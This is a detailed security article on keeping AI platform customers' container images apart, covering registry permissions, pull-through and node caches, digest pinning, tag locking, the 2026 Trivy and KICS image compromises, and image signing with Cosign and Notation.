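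The official vulnerability record, CVE-2026-27771, describes a narrower fault involving source links for Composer, a package manager for PHP. The copy in *CVE-2026-27771* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, doesn't mention container images. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-27771* (2026) shows that Gitea issued the record and credited NoScope. Gitea's release notes, *Gitea 1.26.2 is released* by bircni and lunny, list a corrected permission check for Composer and new labels for private and internal packages. Wiz's *CVE-2026-27771* also mentions container images but traces the cause to the Composer code.

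The two accounts most likely describe different problems under the same number. The Composer fault was a missing check. For container images, the registry may have followed its documented rules while operators expected different ones. According to Forgejo's documentation, an image belongs to a user or organisation, not to a code repository, and anyone can read it if that owner is public. A team that keeps its code in a private repository under a public organisation would therefore publish its images without meaning to.

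GitHub's users would have reason to expect otherwise, because an image linked to a code repository inherits the repository's permissions by default, according to GitHub's *Configuring a package's access control and visibility*. NoScope's account fits this explanation, since it describes the registry feature as behaving exactly as documented when seen from the outside.

Version 1.26.2 came out on 20 May 2026, and NoScope advises everyone to install it. It also notes that the release makes visibility clearer in the interface, but that the underlying permissions model is still a longer-term project. Operators who have updated should still check whether they can pull a private image without logging in.

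For those who can't update, NoScope suggests the setting `REQUIRE_SIGNIN_VIEW`, which requires a login for all content. This keeps strangers out of a shared registry, but not other customers, because they can all log in. The provider also has to make each customer's organisation private, which in Forgejo limits reading to the organisation's members. It should then check this by logging in as test-b and trying to pull test-a's image.

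### Pull-through caches

A pull-through cache is a registry that fetches an image from another registry when somebody first requests it and keeps a copy for later requests. Providers use one to save bandwidth and to keep working when an outside registry is down. It can also bypass the outside registry's access rules. Suppose Harrow has a private image on Docker Hub and has given the provider a password for it:

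1. Harrow's workload requests `harrowlabs/server:v2` through the cache.
2. The cache downloads the image with Harrow's password and stores it under that name.
3. Tarn's workload requests the same name.
4. The cache finds its copy and sends it to Tarn.

Docker Hub would have refused Tarn, but the second request never got there.

Tarn may not have to wait for Harrow, because some operators give the cache one password that can read several customers' private repositories, and the cache fetches any of those images for whoever asks. Images can also become private after the cache has stored them. Unless the cache checks again with the original registry, it keeps serving the stored copy until that copy expires.

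The simplest remedy is to give the shared cache no credentials for outside registries, so that it can fetch only public images. Private images then go directly to the node or through a cache that serves one customer. The shared cache can instead check every request with the outside registry, using the requesting customer's credentials. This still saves most of the bandwidth, because the check needs only the manifest, but workloads can't start while the outside registry is down.

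Customers must not be able to push to the cache's repositories. If they could, one customer might store an altered image under the name of a popular public image, and other customers would receive it.

### Private images left on a shared node

A node also caches images, so Harrow's image stays on the node's disk until the space is needed. If the platform lets customers choose the image address for a workload, Tarn can name Harrow's image and set the pull policy to "IfNotPresent" or "Never". Without a credential check, the node starts a container from Harrow's image for Tarn, who can read the image's files from inside the container.

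The AlwaysPullImages setting prevents this, but no container can then start while the registry is down.

Kubernetes' newer credential check contacts the registry only when a workload presents a credential that hasn't yet pulled the image. In the check's design proposal, *KEP-2535* (2021), before each pull, the kubelet records that it is about to fetch the image. If it crashes during the pull, this record keeps the image from later being mistaken for one that was on the node from the start. After a successful pull, the kubelet records which stored secret the workload used and a hash of the credential inside. Under the policy "Never", which doesn't allow a new pull, it refuses to start a container whose secret matches no record.

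If the kubelet can't read a record, it acts as if there were none and requires a new check.

The operator chooses which local images the check covers:

| Setting | Local images that any workload can use without a check |
|---|---|
| NeverVerify | All of them |
| NeverVerifyPreloadedImages (the default) | Those that something other than the kubelet put on the node |
| NeverVerifyAllowListedImages | Of those, only the ones on the operator's list |
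| AlwaysVerify | None |

For nodes that several customers share, the third setting is a good choice, with a list containing only `registry.example/platform/*`. Platform images that the provider has preloaded on the node then start without a check, while customers' images always need one.

#### Where the credential check doesn't help

The check separates customers only if they have different credentials. When the kubelet pulls an image with a credential that belongs to the whole node, it marks the image as available to every workload on that node. The provider in the reach example gives all its nodes one pull key, so it would gain nothing from the check. Copying one shared secret into every customer's namespace doesn't help either, because the hashes match. Each customer needs its own pull credentials, either as a separate secret or through a service account.

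The check also does not enforce the withdrawal of access. A credential that has pulled an image still gives access to the local copy after it expires. KEP-2535 advises operators concerned about this to use the "Always" policy.

The proposal and Kubernetes' documentation differ on replaced credentials. In the proposal, the kubelet accepts a secret whose contents have changed as long as it is recognisably the same secret. According to the documentation, a new or replaced credential requires a new pull. Operators who rely on either behaviour should test it on the version they run.

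If the operator switches the check off for a while, the kubelet keeps no records of the images it pulls during that time. When the operator switches the check back on, the kubelet treats those images as preloaded, and under the default setting any workload on the node can use them. The same happens if somebody deletes the folder of records and restarts the kubelet.

The check first appeared as an alpha feature in version 1.33, according to Kubernetes (2025), reached beta in version 1.35, and is still in beta. Sharma and colleagues do not list it among the features that became stable in version 1.37, in August 2026. The next version, 1.38, was still in preparation in October, according to *Week Ending October 04, 2026* (Last Week in Kubernetes Development, 2026).

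To test a node, the operator runs a private image there as test-a, then starts a second workload on the same node as test-b, using the same image. The second workload should fail under both the "IfNotPresent" and "Never" pull policies. The kubelet's counter `image_mustpull_checks_total` shows whether the check ran. Running the second workload on a different node proves nothing, because that node may have no copy of the image.

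### Reused names of deleted customers

Suppose Harrow closes its account, and a year later a stranger signs up under the name `harrow`. If the provider never deleted the old repository and its access rule refers to the name, the stranger can pull Harrow's source code and model weights. If some of Harrow's former clients still have workloads that pull `customers/harrow/translator:v1`, the stranger can also decide what those workloads run.

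Hugging Face may use customers' names in the addresses of its Spaces images. In *Docker registry for new Spaces returns 404*, a bug report on the company's forum, a user describes successfully logging in to `registry.hf.space` with a Hugging Face access token with write permission. When the user requested the tags for `username/agent` without a credential, the registry returned a "not found" error instead of the authorisation error the user expected.

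This is weak evidence about how Spaces works. The user may have had the wrong address, and some registries give the same reply for a repository that doesn't exist and for one the caller isn't allowed to see. The report suggests the registry accepts Hugging Face's access tokens, but it doesn't show which repositories a token can open or whether build workers push to this registry.

The random identifiers that guard against prefix mistakes also solve this problem, if the provider never issues the same one twice. Harrow's repository might be `customers/c-7f3a91d2/translator`, and the name "Harrow" would appear only on the website. When Harrow leaves, the provider should first stop its workloads and revoke its credentials, then delete the repository and any copies in caches and on nodes. The provider should also delete access rules that mention the old identifier, although a forgotten rule does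 little harm if no future customer can receive that identifier.

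## Deploying by digest and locking tags

Separate repositories don't protect Harrow from an attacker whose credential can write to Harrow's own repository. If Harrow's workload names its image by tag, the attacker can move the tag to an altered image. Harrow can instead pin the image, which means naming it by digest (the hash of its manifest), so that moving the tag doesn't change what the workload runs. A provider can also lock tags, so that the registry rejects attempts to move them.

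### How a node checks a pinned image

Harrow's workload can name its image in either of these ways:

```
registry.example/customers/harrow/translator:v1
registry.example/customers/harrow/translator@sha256:3f9a...
```

With the second address, the node also checks the manifest's hash against the digest it already has. If they differ, the pull fails and the container doesn't start. The check works even if an attacker controls the registry server, because nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

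The node makes these checks when it downloads the image. It doesn't normally hash the unpacked files again each time a container starts, so pinning doesn't protect against an intruder who has administrator rights on the node.

Pinning the digest of a scanned image also ensures that the same image runs later. Google Cloud's *Container concepts* warns that a scan's results are valid only for the image scanned, and that the tag may point to a different image by the time somebody deploys it.

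### Recording the digest and deploying from it

The provider needs a trustworthy source for each digest. For Harrow's translator, the procedure could be:

1. The push program calculates the digest of the finished image before it uploads anything.
2. It pushes the image and adds the digest to a deployment record, a database outside the registry.
3. The control software reads the digest from the record and puts it in the workload's settings.
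4. The node pulls the image by digest and checks it.

After Harrow's Monday release and Thursday fix, the record would contain:

```
build   customer   application   tag   digest
20411   harrow     translator    v1    sha256:3f9a...
20467   harrow     translator    v1    sha256:c071...
```

Harrow used the same tag twice, but the record still distinguishes the two builds. The control software returns to Monday's version by deploying the digest from build 20411.

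The order of the first two steps matters. If the push program uploaded the image and then looked up `v1`'s digest in the registry, an attacker could move the tag in between, and the program would record the digest of the attacker's image.

No registry credential should give access to the record. The push program can add rows, the control software can read them, and no account in everyday use can edit an existing row.

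Builds need pinned inputs too. Harrow's Dockerfile starts from `registry.example/platform/python-gpu:3`, and the control software can replace that tag with a recorded digest before the build.

### Replacing leftover tags at admission

Some workloads will still arrive with a tag, perhaps from an old script or a customer's settings file. An admission rule can look up the tag and replace it with a digest before the cluster stores the workload.

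The rule should look up the tag in the provider's record rather than in the registry, because if an attacker has already moved the tag, a registry lookup will pin the altered image. Public images that the provider didn't build have no build entry in the record, so somebody should review each one and add its digest to the record before any workload uses it.

The rule should replace the tag with a digest once per release. In Kubernetes, a long-lived service usually runs as a Deployment, which contains a template from which the cluster creates pods, the running copies of the service. If the rule changes only the pods, the template keeps the tag, and the rule looks it up again whenever the cluster replaces or adds a pod. Harrow could then have Monday's and Thursday's builds running at the same time. The rule should therefore change the template, so that every copy uses the same digest until Harrow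 releases a new version.

A second rule should reject any image address that still lacks a digest, including those of helper containers that run before or beside the main one. The cluster should also refuse new workloads when the service that replaces tags with digests is down. An outage of that service would then stop deployments, but otherwise tags would get through unchecked.

The operator can test all of this with the test-a account:

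- Push a harmless image, deploy it, then push a different one under the same tag without adding it to the record. Start another copy of the workload on a node that has never run it. The node should run the first image.
- Submit a workload that names the tag. The cluster should replace the tag with the first image's digest or refuse the workload.
- On a separate test registry, change one byte of a stored layer and pull the image by digest onto an empty node. The pull should fail.

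### Locking tags in the registry

Tag immutability is a registry setting that stops anyone from moving an existing tag. It is still useful to a provider that deploys by digest, because staff, scripts and customers will go on pulling some images by tag. Most registries leave tags movable unless the operator changes the setting. Their documentation describes these options:

| Registry | What the operator can lock | Main limitation |
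|---|---|---|
| Amazon ECR | All tags in a repository, apart from listed exceptions | One command makes the tags movable again |
| Google Artifact Registry | Tags in a repository | Untagged images can still be deleted |
| Azure Container Registry | A tag, a manifest or a whole repository | Tag and manifest have separate locks, and one command removes either |
| Docker Hub | All tags, or those that match a pattern | The documentation marks the feature as beta |
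| Harbor | Tags that match a project's rules | Other tags on a locked image can still be deleted |
| Red Hat Quay | Single tags, or those that match a pattern | Users with write access can switch a single tag's lock on or off |
| GitLab | Tags that match one of up to five rules per project | Project owners can delete the rules |

On Amazon's registry, a push to a locked tag fails with the error `ImageTagAlreadyExistsException`. Since July 2025, operators have been able to exempt chosen tags, such as `latest` (AWS, *Amazon ECR now supports exceptions to tag immutability*, 2025). AWS's *Preventing image tags from being overwritten in Amazon ECR* still first says that the setting covers all tags or none, but its later instructions include the exceptions. AWS recommends leaving tags movable in pull-through caches so cached images can be updated.

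In Azure, a lock on the registry resource is easy to mistake for a lock on its images. According to Microsoft's *Lock a container image in an Azure container registry*, the resource lock protects the registry's management settings, but people can still change and delete the images inside. To protect an image, the operator has to lock its tag and its manifest.

GitLab's *Immutable container tags* explains that new rules may take effect only when existing login tokens expire, which can take 15 minutes on GitLab.com. The page marks the feature as beta, though GitLab's *Update Container Registry immutable tags maturity from Beta to GA* shows that the company was planning to drop that label in early 2026.

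#### What an attacker with write access can still do

A lock protects only tags that already exist. If Harrow's latest release is `v7`, an attacker can push an altered image as `v8` before Harrow does, and the registry will then reject Harrow's genuine `v8`. The push program should treat an unexpected "tag already exists" error as a possible attack and alert somebody. GitLab can also restrict who may create tags that match a pattern, which helps if the stolen credential belongs to a less privileged user.

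An attacker with deletion rights may be able to cause an outage. Under Google's rules, nobody can delete an image while it has a locked tag, but untagged images have no such protection. A pinned image becomes untagged when somebody moves its only tag to a newer build. If an attacker then deletes the image, existing copies keep running, but a new node can't fetch it. An automatic clean-up job can cause the same failure. The provider can prevent both by giving every build its own locked tag, such as `build-20411`, and keeping that tag as long as any workload uses the image.

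Harbor's *Tag Immutability Rules* explains that when several tags point to one image, locking one of them also prevents anyone from overwriting or deleting the image. However, a user can still delete the other tags, which would break any script that pulls the image by one of those tags.

The attacker may also be able to remove the lock. On Amazon and Azure, this takes one command from an identity with the right to change the setting, so the provider should withhold that right from every credential that pushes images. This separation is harder on Quay, where users with write access control the locks on individual tags, according to Red Hat's *Immutable tags overview*. Administrators can also set rules that lock matching tags automatically. The documentation doesn't make clear whether a user with only write access can undo these automatic locks, so an operator should test this with a push credential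 before relying on them.

### The Trivy and KICS compromises

In March 2026, attackers used stolen publishing credentials to publish malicious images of Trivy, a vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security. In April, they did the same with KICS, a scanner from Checkmarx that looks for mistakes in infrastructure settings. Both are public developer tools, and neither attack involved images belonging to an AI platform's customers or crossed from one customer's account into another's. The cases are still good evidence that attackers who obtain push access use it to plant malicious images.

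The Trivy attack began in late February, when attackers took a privileged token from the project's automation on GitHub, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March the attackers triggered Trivy's release pipeline, which built a malicious version 0.69.4 and sent it to three registries. On 22 March they used other stolen credentials to push two more versions directly to Docker Hub. Burckhardt (2026), writing for the security company Socket, reported that these two had no matching releases on GitHub.

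The Trivy attack gave intruders access to Checkmarx's GitHub repositories, according to Checkmarx (2026). On 22 April, somebody logged in to Docker Hub with valid Checkmarx credentials and pushed altered KICS images.

| Image and tags | Registry | New or overwritten | Available in 2026 (UTC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy `0.69.4` | Docker Hub, GitHub's registry, Amazon's public registry | New | 19 March, 18:22 to about 21:42 |
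| Trivy `0.69.5`, `0.69.6` | Docker Hub | New | 22 March, 15:43 to 23 March, about 01:40 |
| Trivy `latest` | The same registries as each release | Overwritten several times | At times between 19 and 23 March |
| KICS `v2.1.21`, `v2.1.21-debian` | Docker Hub | New | 22 April, 12:31 to 12:59 |
| KICS `latest`, `alpine`, `debian`, `v2.1.20`, `v2.1.20-debian` | Docker Hub | Overwritten | 22 April, 12:31 to 12:59 |

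The times for Trivy's numbered versions come from Aqua's advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (GitHub, 2026). Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) differs slightly, putting the deletion of `0.69.4` from Docker Hub at 22:20. It also reports that the attackers moved `latest` to compromised content again at 03:26 on 20 March, after Aqua's first clean-up. The KICS times come from Checkmarx, and Docker identified which KICS tags were new and which were overwritten.

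Docker Hub accepted the malicious Trivy images because the credentials were genuine. Docker describes the pushes as indistinguishable from Aqua's normal activity.

#### Who was protected

In both attacks, users who had already pinned a digest kept receiving the clean image. Aqua's advisory lists Trivy images referenced by digest as unaffected. This is true of digests recorded before 19 March, but anyone who pinned the digest of `0.69.4` that evening would have pinned the malware.

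Using a version tag protected Trivy users, because `0.69.3` stayed clean, but it did not protect KICS users, because the attackers overwrote `v2.1.20`. Docker counts `v2.1.20` among the five tags that the attackers overwrote, and Checkmarx includes it in its own list of malicious tags, although Checkmarx also says the malicious files "did not override previously published, known safe versions". That statement holds for users who pinned a digest, since the old image still existed under its original digest. Users who pulled `v2.1.20` by tag during those 28 minutes received the altered image.

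Locking tags would have helped only partly. If Checkmarx had locked all its tags, and the stolen credentials couldn't unlock them, Docker Hub would have rejected the five overwrites but accepted the two new tags. Locking would have helped Trivy less, because its three malicious versions all used new tags. The only Trivy tag the attackers overwrote was `latest`, which publishers usually leave unlocked so they can point it to each new release.

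A lock can also preserve an attacker's changes. During the Trivy attack, the attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags on trivy-action, a component that runs Trivy in GitHub's automation service. These tags label source code rather than images, but the mechanism is similar. GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside each altered tag, and Aqua Security thinks the attackers may have locked the tags on purpose after moving them. Aqua deleted the tags but couldn't reuse their names, so it republished most of the old versions under new ones. On Quay, a developer can lock a tag by adding the label `quay.immutable=true` during the build, and an attacker with push access could do the same to an altered image. Before trusting a locked tag, an operator should compare its digest with the deployment record.

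These attacks could have affected an AI provider whose push program scanned every customer's image with `aquasec/trivy:latest`. The malware searched Docker's configuration file for registry logins, so it could have stolen the provider's push credential. Providers should pin the outside tools they use to build and push images, and run scanners on machines that hold no push credential.

### Where pinning falls short

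#### Tampering with the record

Once workloads start by digest, an attacker has a reason to target the deployment record. Someone who can add rows to it needs no registry credential to roll Harrow back to an old version with a known flaw. If they also have push access, they can deploy any code. The provider should log every new row and let the control software deploy only digests recorded for that customer.

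The push program remains a weak point because it supplies both the image and the digest. An attacker who takes it over can push an altered image and record the matching digest, and every later check will pass.

#### Images altered before the provider records a digest

A digest shows that an image hasn't changed since somebody calculated the hash, but not that the image was clean at the time. For Trivy 0.69.4, the attackers made the release pipeline download malicious source files and skip a validation step, so the digest matched an image that was already malicious. The package tampering that Wiz found possible at IBM would also have happened before the image had a digest. Docker therefore advises users to verify the signed record of who built an image and from what source, if there is one.

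#### Files downloaded after the start

A pinned program can still download components that aren't pinned. Some users had pinned trivy-action to a version from before April 2025. They received a clean copy, but that copy fetched a second component, setup-trivy, by tag, and the attackers had replaced that component.

A container image that downloads model weights when it starts has the same gap. If Harrow's start command always fetches the newest weights, an attacker who can replace the weights file can change the translations without changing the image's digest. Harrow should specify one version of the weights and have the program check the file's hash before loading it.

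#### Missed security updates

A pinned image stays the same when its maker publishes a fix, so someone has to update the pin. A provider that pins every image without assigning this job will gradually accumulate unpatched flaws.

Suppose the provider fixes a vulnerability in its `python-gpu` base image and records the new digest so that later builds use the corrected version. The 400 existing customer images still contain the old layers, so the provider also has to rebuild and redeploy them. If the deployment record includes the base image's digest for every build, the provider can list the affected customers with one query. It can then update a few workloads, watch for errors and update the rest. Afterwards it should mark the old digests as withdrawn and have the admission rule refuse them, or an old script could redeploy the vulnerable version.

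Moving the pin on an outside tool too quickly is also risky. Software that automatically adopts each new release could have pinned Trivy 0.69.4 within minutes. Waiting a day would have avoided every malicious version tag in the table, because none stayed up for more than about ten hours. The wait would also delay urgent fixes, so the provider needs a way for a person to approve one sooner.

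## Signing images and checking signatures before they run

Deploying by digest doesn't stop an attacker who can write to both the registry and the deployment record, because every hash will match. A digital signature makes such an attack harder because it is evidence that the holder of a particular private key approved a particular digest. A cluster can check the signature with the matching public key, without trusting the registry or the record.

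Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, point out that a checksum verifies content but not who published it. They also argue that a registry's login rules and audit logs stop protecting software once it leaves the registry, whereas a signature stays with it. They rate signing as somewhere between optional and important when users fetch software straight from a central registry, and as important when they fetch it through mirrors or caches. A provider that runs pull-through caches therefore has more reason to sign than one whose nodes all pull from a single registry.

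### Signing with Cosign

Cosign is a command-line tool from Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. It can sign with a stored key or with an identity, such as an email address or an automated build job.

#### Stored keys

The provider creates a key pair and gives the public key to its clusters. It can keep the private key in a cloud key management service, which signs on request without handing out the key. Sigstore's *Signing Containers* lists the services that Cosign supports, including those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. To sign Harrow's Thursday build with a key at Amazon, the command would be:

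```
cosign sign --key awskms://[ENDPOINT]/[KEY] \
  registry.example/customers/harrow/translator@sha256:c071...
```

Cosign then does the following:

1. It writes a short statement that contains the image's digest.
2. It asks the key service to sign the statement.
3. It uploads the signed statement to the registry as a separate item that refers to the image, so the image's own digest doesn't change.

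Before the translator runs, a verifier in the cluster fetches the signatures attached to its image's digest. It checks each signature with the public key and compares the digest in the signed statement with the image's digest. The translator can run if at least one signature passes both checks.

The command above names the image by digest so that Cosign signs exactly that image. If it named the tag `v1` instead, Cosign would look up the tag in the registry, and if an attacker had just moved the tag to an altered image, Cosign would sign the altered image.

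An attacker with write access to the registry can't forge a signature but may be able to delete one, and the cluster would then refuse a genuine image. Cosign can save a signature to a file as well as upload it, so the provider can keep a copy outside the registry.

#### Identities and short-lived certificates

A stored key works until somebody replaces it, and a thief can use it for just as long. Cosign's default method avoids keeping a key at all. Sigstore describes the exchange, which for one of the provider's platform images would go like this:

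1. The build pipeline proves its identity through OpenID Connect, a standard login protocol.
2. Cosign creates a new key pair for this one signature.
3. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the identity and issues a certificate that links it to the new public key. The certificate is valid for only a few minutes.
4. Cosign signs the image's digest and discards the private key.
5. Rekor, a public log, records the signature, the certificate and the time.

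Rekor only allows additions. It builds a hash tree by hashing its entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on up to a single root value. To prove that an entry is in the log, Rekor supplies the few hashes that connect it to the root, about 20 for a log with a million entries. Removing or changing the entry later would change the root.

The verifier needs to know which identity to expect and which login service vouched for it:

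```
cosign verify \
  --certificate-identity=https://ci.example/platform/release \
  --certificate-oidc-issuer=https://login.example \
  registry.example/platform/python-gpu@sha256:91be...
```

The verifier checks that the log entry was made during the minutes when the certificate was valid. The certificate has usually expired by the time anyone verifies the image, but the signature still counts because the log records when it was made.

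An operator shouldn't copy the sample command for containers in Sigstore's quickstart guide. The command sets both the identity and the login service to `.*`, a pattern that matches anything, so that the example works for every reader. On a real cluster, an attacker could sign an altered image with a personal Google account, and the image would pass the check.

For Harrow's translator, a stored key is probably the better choice, because only the provider's own clusters need to verify customers' images. But by default, Cosign records even signatures made with a stored key in the public log, which would show outsiders the digest and time of every customer's build. The provider has to turn off this logging when it signs customers' images, and set its verifiers to accept those signatures without a log entry. A public record is more useful for platform images, because there are fewer of them and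 they affect everyone.

### Notation, managed signing and the end of Docker Content Trust

Notation, from the Notary Project, is the main alternative to Cosign. Both store signatures beside the image in the registry, but verifiers using Notation decide whom to trust through conventional certificates. The operator lists the certificate authorities and signers to accept, and the signer keeps a private key for the life of its certificate. Notation needs no public log. A plug-in that AWS (2024) released as open source connects Notation to AWS Signer, Amazon's signing service, and adds a way to revoke signatures.

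Cosign is changing its signature format. Version 3 puts the signature, certificate and log evidence into one bundle by default, which lets a verifier work offline. According to Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available*, version 4 will remove the older functions and about half of the tool's command options. Operators should check that the cluster's verifier can read the new bundles before upgrading the signing tool.

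Amazon added signing to its registry on 21 November 2025 (AWS, *Amazon ECR now supports managed container image signing*, 2025). The operator writes a rule that links repository names to a signing profile, and the registry has AWS Signer sign each matching image in Notation's format as it arrives.

This saves work, but it makes the signature depend on the push credential. According to AWS's *Managed signing*, the registry signs with the identity of whoever pushes the image, if that identity has the `signer:SignPayload` permission. An attacker who steals a push credential with that permission automatically gets a valid signature. The provider should therefore grant that permission only to the push program. An altered image pushed with the control software's credential would then be unsigned, though an attacker with the push program's credential could still get one signed.

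A second problem is that Amazon allows only ten signing rules per registry. With 400 customers in one registry, many must share a signing profile, so checking the profile alone can't distinguish Harrow's image from Tarn's. A provider avoids this by giving each customer a separate cloud account, which has its own registry and rules.

On 8 December 2026, Docker will shut down the service behind Docker Content Trust, the first widely available signing system for images. Docker says that nobody maintains the underlying software any more and that fewer than 0.05% of Docker Hub pulls rely on it. Ordinary pulls will continue to work, but scripts that set `DOCKER_CONTENT_TRUST=1` and cluster rules that check for the old signatures will not. Docker can't supply replacement signatures, so publishers have to sign their images again with Cosign or Notation. Microsoft has also deprecated the system in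 Azure's registry and says it will remove it on 31 March 2028. It recommends the Notary Project's tools instead.

### A signature policy for a shared service

A rule that accepts any image with the provider's signature would fail on a shared platform. Suppose Tarn is hostile and has obtained a credential that can push to Harrow's repository:

1. Tarn submits a malicious program as its own application.
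2. The provider builds it and signs the image, as it does for every customer.
3. Tarn copies the image and its signature to `customers/harrow/translator`.
4. Somebody deploys Harrow's translator from that repository.
5. The cluster finds a genuine signature from the provider and starts Tarn's program with Harrow's secrets.

An ordinary signature doesn't prevent this because it covers an image's content, not its location. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that Sigstore's log records who signed an artifact but not which registry distributed it, and that the signature is the same wherever somebody uploads the artifact.

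#### Naming the customer in the signed statement

The provider can add the customer's name to what it signs. Cosign accepts extra fields, called annotations, when it signs:

```
cosign sign --key awskms://[ENDPOINT]/[KEY] \
  -a customer=harrow -a app=translator -a build=20467 \
  registry.example/customers/harrow/translator@sha256:c071...
```

Tarn can't change `customer=tarn` to `customer=harrow` on its own image without breaking the signature. When Tarn's image turns up in Harrow's repository, the cluster compares the signed name with the customer it is about to run the image for, and refuses. (A real system should use the permanent random identifiers described earlier.)

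Both names in that comparison have to come from sources that customers can't edit. The signing service should take one name from the control software's record of the build, not from the customer's settings or the image. The cluster should take the other from its own list of which customer owns which namespace, rather than from the labels on a workload, which a customer may be able to edit.

If two customers build identical images, the digests will be the same. This causes no trouble, since Cosign can attach several signatures to one image, each with a different customer's name.

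A provider could instead give each customer a separate signing key. Someone who stole one key could then sign only for that customer. But if a single service can use all 400 keys, an attacker who takes over the service can sign for everyone. Using one key and putting the customer's name in the statement is simpler to run and has the same weakness.

#### Which signer for which repository

For the example provider, the full policy might be:

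| Repository | Accepted signer | What the signed statement must contain | Where the image may run |
|---|---|---|---|
| `platform/*` | Platform build pipeline | The provider's source repository and release branch | Any namespace that needs it |
| `customers/harrow/*` | Signing service for customer images | `customer=harrow` | Harrow's namespace |
| Copies of outside images | A reviewer on the provider's staff | The name of the approved tool | The provider's own namespaces |
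| Anything else | Nobody | | Nowhere |

The platform pipeline and the customers' signing service need different keys or identities. If the cluster accepted the customers' signer for platform images, Tarn could get its program signed in the normal way and then try to put it in a platform repository, from which it would reach 400 customers.

Build workers should apply the same policy to base images. A build doesn't normally check its base image's signature, so the control software has to verify the signature before it passes the image's digest to the build.

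#### Checking the source as well as the signer

For platform images, the policy in the table also requires a particular source. The source is recorded in the image's provenance, which Cosign can attach as an attestation, a signed document that can hold more information than an annotation.

Attackers can produce provenance too, so its existence proves little. The altered KICS images of April 2026 had provenance, but Docker examined it and found that the images came from an unfamiliar source repository created one day before the push. This helped Docker identify the attack within about half an hour. A cluster that required provenance from Checkmarx's own source repository could have refused the images at once.

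It is harder to choose how exact the requirement should be. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, studied packages for programming languages rather than containers, but many of them carry the same Sigstore certificates. A certificate for an automated build names the repository, the build script and the Git branch or tag:

```
https://github.com/nodejs/undici/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/heads/main
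```

Santos-Grueiro simulated a rule that raises an alert whenever any part of this identity is new. It flagged 75.8% of packages with at least two releases signed this way, largely because the branch or tag had changed. Operators tend to switch off a check that is wrong so often. Accepting every branch is too permissive, because someone with limited access to the source code might be able to create a branch and sign from it. The provider controls its own pipeline, so it can always release platform images from one protected branch and require exactly that identity.

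If a project uses a build script from another repository, the identity in the signing certificate names the repository that holds the script, and a separate field names the source code. A policy that checks only the identity would accept images from any project that uses the same script.

### How the check works in a cluster

Fotiou, Georgiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services*, built a complete system of this kind with Cosign's certificate authority and public log. Kyverno, a program that enforces rules in Kubernetes clusters, decides whether an image may run. In the design, four conditions must all hold:

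- The signature matches the image's digest.
- The certificate is genuine and names somebody on the list of authorised signers.
- The log contains the signature.
- The log's timestamp falls within the certificate's validity period.

By their analysis, the rule stops an attacker who changes an image in transit or uploads an unsigned one to the registry. It doesn't stop an attacker who takes over an authorised identity, because all four conditions then hold. The log entry remains as evidence, but the owner has to notice it.

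An operator can test such a rule with the test accounts from the earlier sections, preferably on a separate cluster, since one of the tests stops the verifier:

| Attempt | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Deploy test-a's signed image in test-a's namespace | It runs |
| Deploy an unsigned image there | Refusal |
| Deploy an image signed with a key the tester has just created | Refusal |
| Copy test-b's image and signature to test-a's repository and deploy it for test-a | Refusal |
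| Copy test-a's image and signature to the platform test repository and deploy it from there | Refusal |
| Stop the verifier and deploy an unsigned image | Refusal |
| Deploy a correctly signed build that the provider has withdrawn | Refusal |

### Ways around the check

#### Images that never pass through admission

An admission check applies only to workloads submitted to the cluster. Kubernetes nodes can also start containers from files on their own disks, and an intruder with administrator rights on a node can start anything. Staff computers and build scripts that pull images directly also bypass the check.

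The node's container runtime, the program that starts containers, can also check signatures. *Comparing Security and Efficiency of WebAssembly and Linux Containers in Kubernetes Cloud* (2024) describes this for CRI-O, the runtime in Red Hat's OpenShift. CRI-O follows a policy that lists the accepted signers for each image source, and an operator can forbid all other sources. This covers containers that bypass admission, but a check based only on sources and signers can't determine which customer a container is for, so it works best alongside the admission check. Neither check stops an intruder who can already change the node's settings.

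#### A verifier that is down

Kubernetes usually calls a signature verifier over the network, and the operator decides what happens if the verifier doesn't respond. The cluster refuses the workload under `failurePolicy: Fail` and lets it in unchecked under `failurePolicy: Ignore`. An attacker might cause this failure, for instance by attaching thousands of signatures to an image so that the verifier times out.

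Amazon's sample verifier for its container service, described in AWS's *Streamline container image signatures with Amazon ECR managed signing*, offers a similar choice. `BLOCK_ON_FAILURE` stops a deployment when the check fails, while `LOG_ON_FAILURE` only records the failure. Logging is useful for the first weeks, when the operator is still finding unsigned images. But it gives no protection, and a team can easily forget to switch to blocking.

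With `Fail`, if every copy of the verifier stops, the cluster can't start new workloads, including a replacement verifier, because a running verifier must check them first, so operators usually exempt the verifier's own namespace from the check. No customer should be able to create workloads in that namespace, and the verifier's image should be pinned to a fixed digest. Running several copies on different nodes makes it less likely that they all stop at once.

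#### A tag that moves after the check

If a workload names its image by a tag such as `v1`, the verifier looks up the tag to check the image, and the node looks it up again to pull the image. An attacker who moves the tag between the two lookups can get an unsigned image to run even though the verifier is working. The rule that replaces tags with digests therefore has to run before the signature check, so that the verifier and the node use the same digest. AWS's walkthrough deploys its sample image by tag, and an operator who adapts it should use a digest instead.

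#### A signing key within the attacker's reach

Cosign can read a private key from an environment variable or a Kubernetes secret. Both are convenient but risky. At SAP and Alibaba, the researchers found registry credentials in Kubernetes secrets, and an attacker who finds the signing key stored with the push credential can sign whatever they push. The key should stay in a separate service that accepts signing requests only from the push program.

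One-time keys don't remove this danger. In Fotiou and colleagues' system, a build machine holds a token that lets it request signatures, and a thief can use the token without seeing a key. As a remedy, they propose that a monitor watch the public log and report each new signature in the organisation's name, and that the cluster also wait a set time after the log entry before accepting an image.

If the monitor checks the log every 30 minutes and staff need another 30 to investigate and block a digest, a one-hour wait would usually keep a falsely signed image from running. It would also delay every urgent fix by an hour. The example provider could apply the wait only to its 12 platform images, where a mistake affects everybody, so that Harrow's bug fixes aren't delayed.

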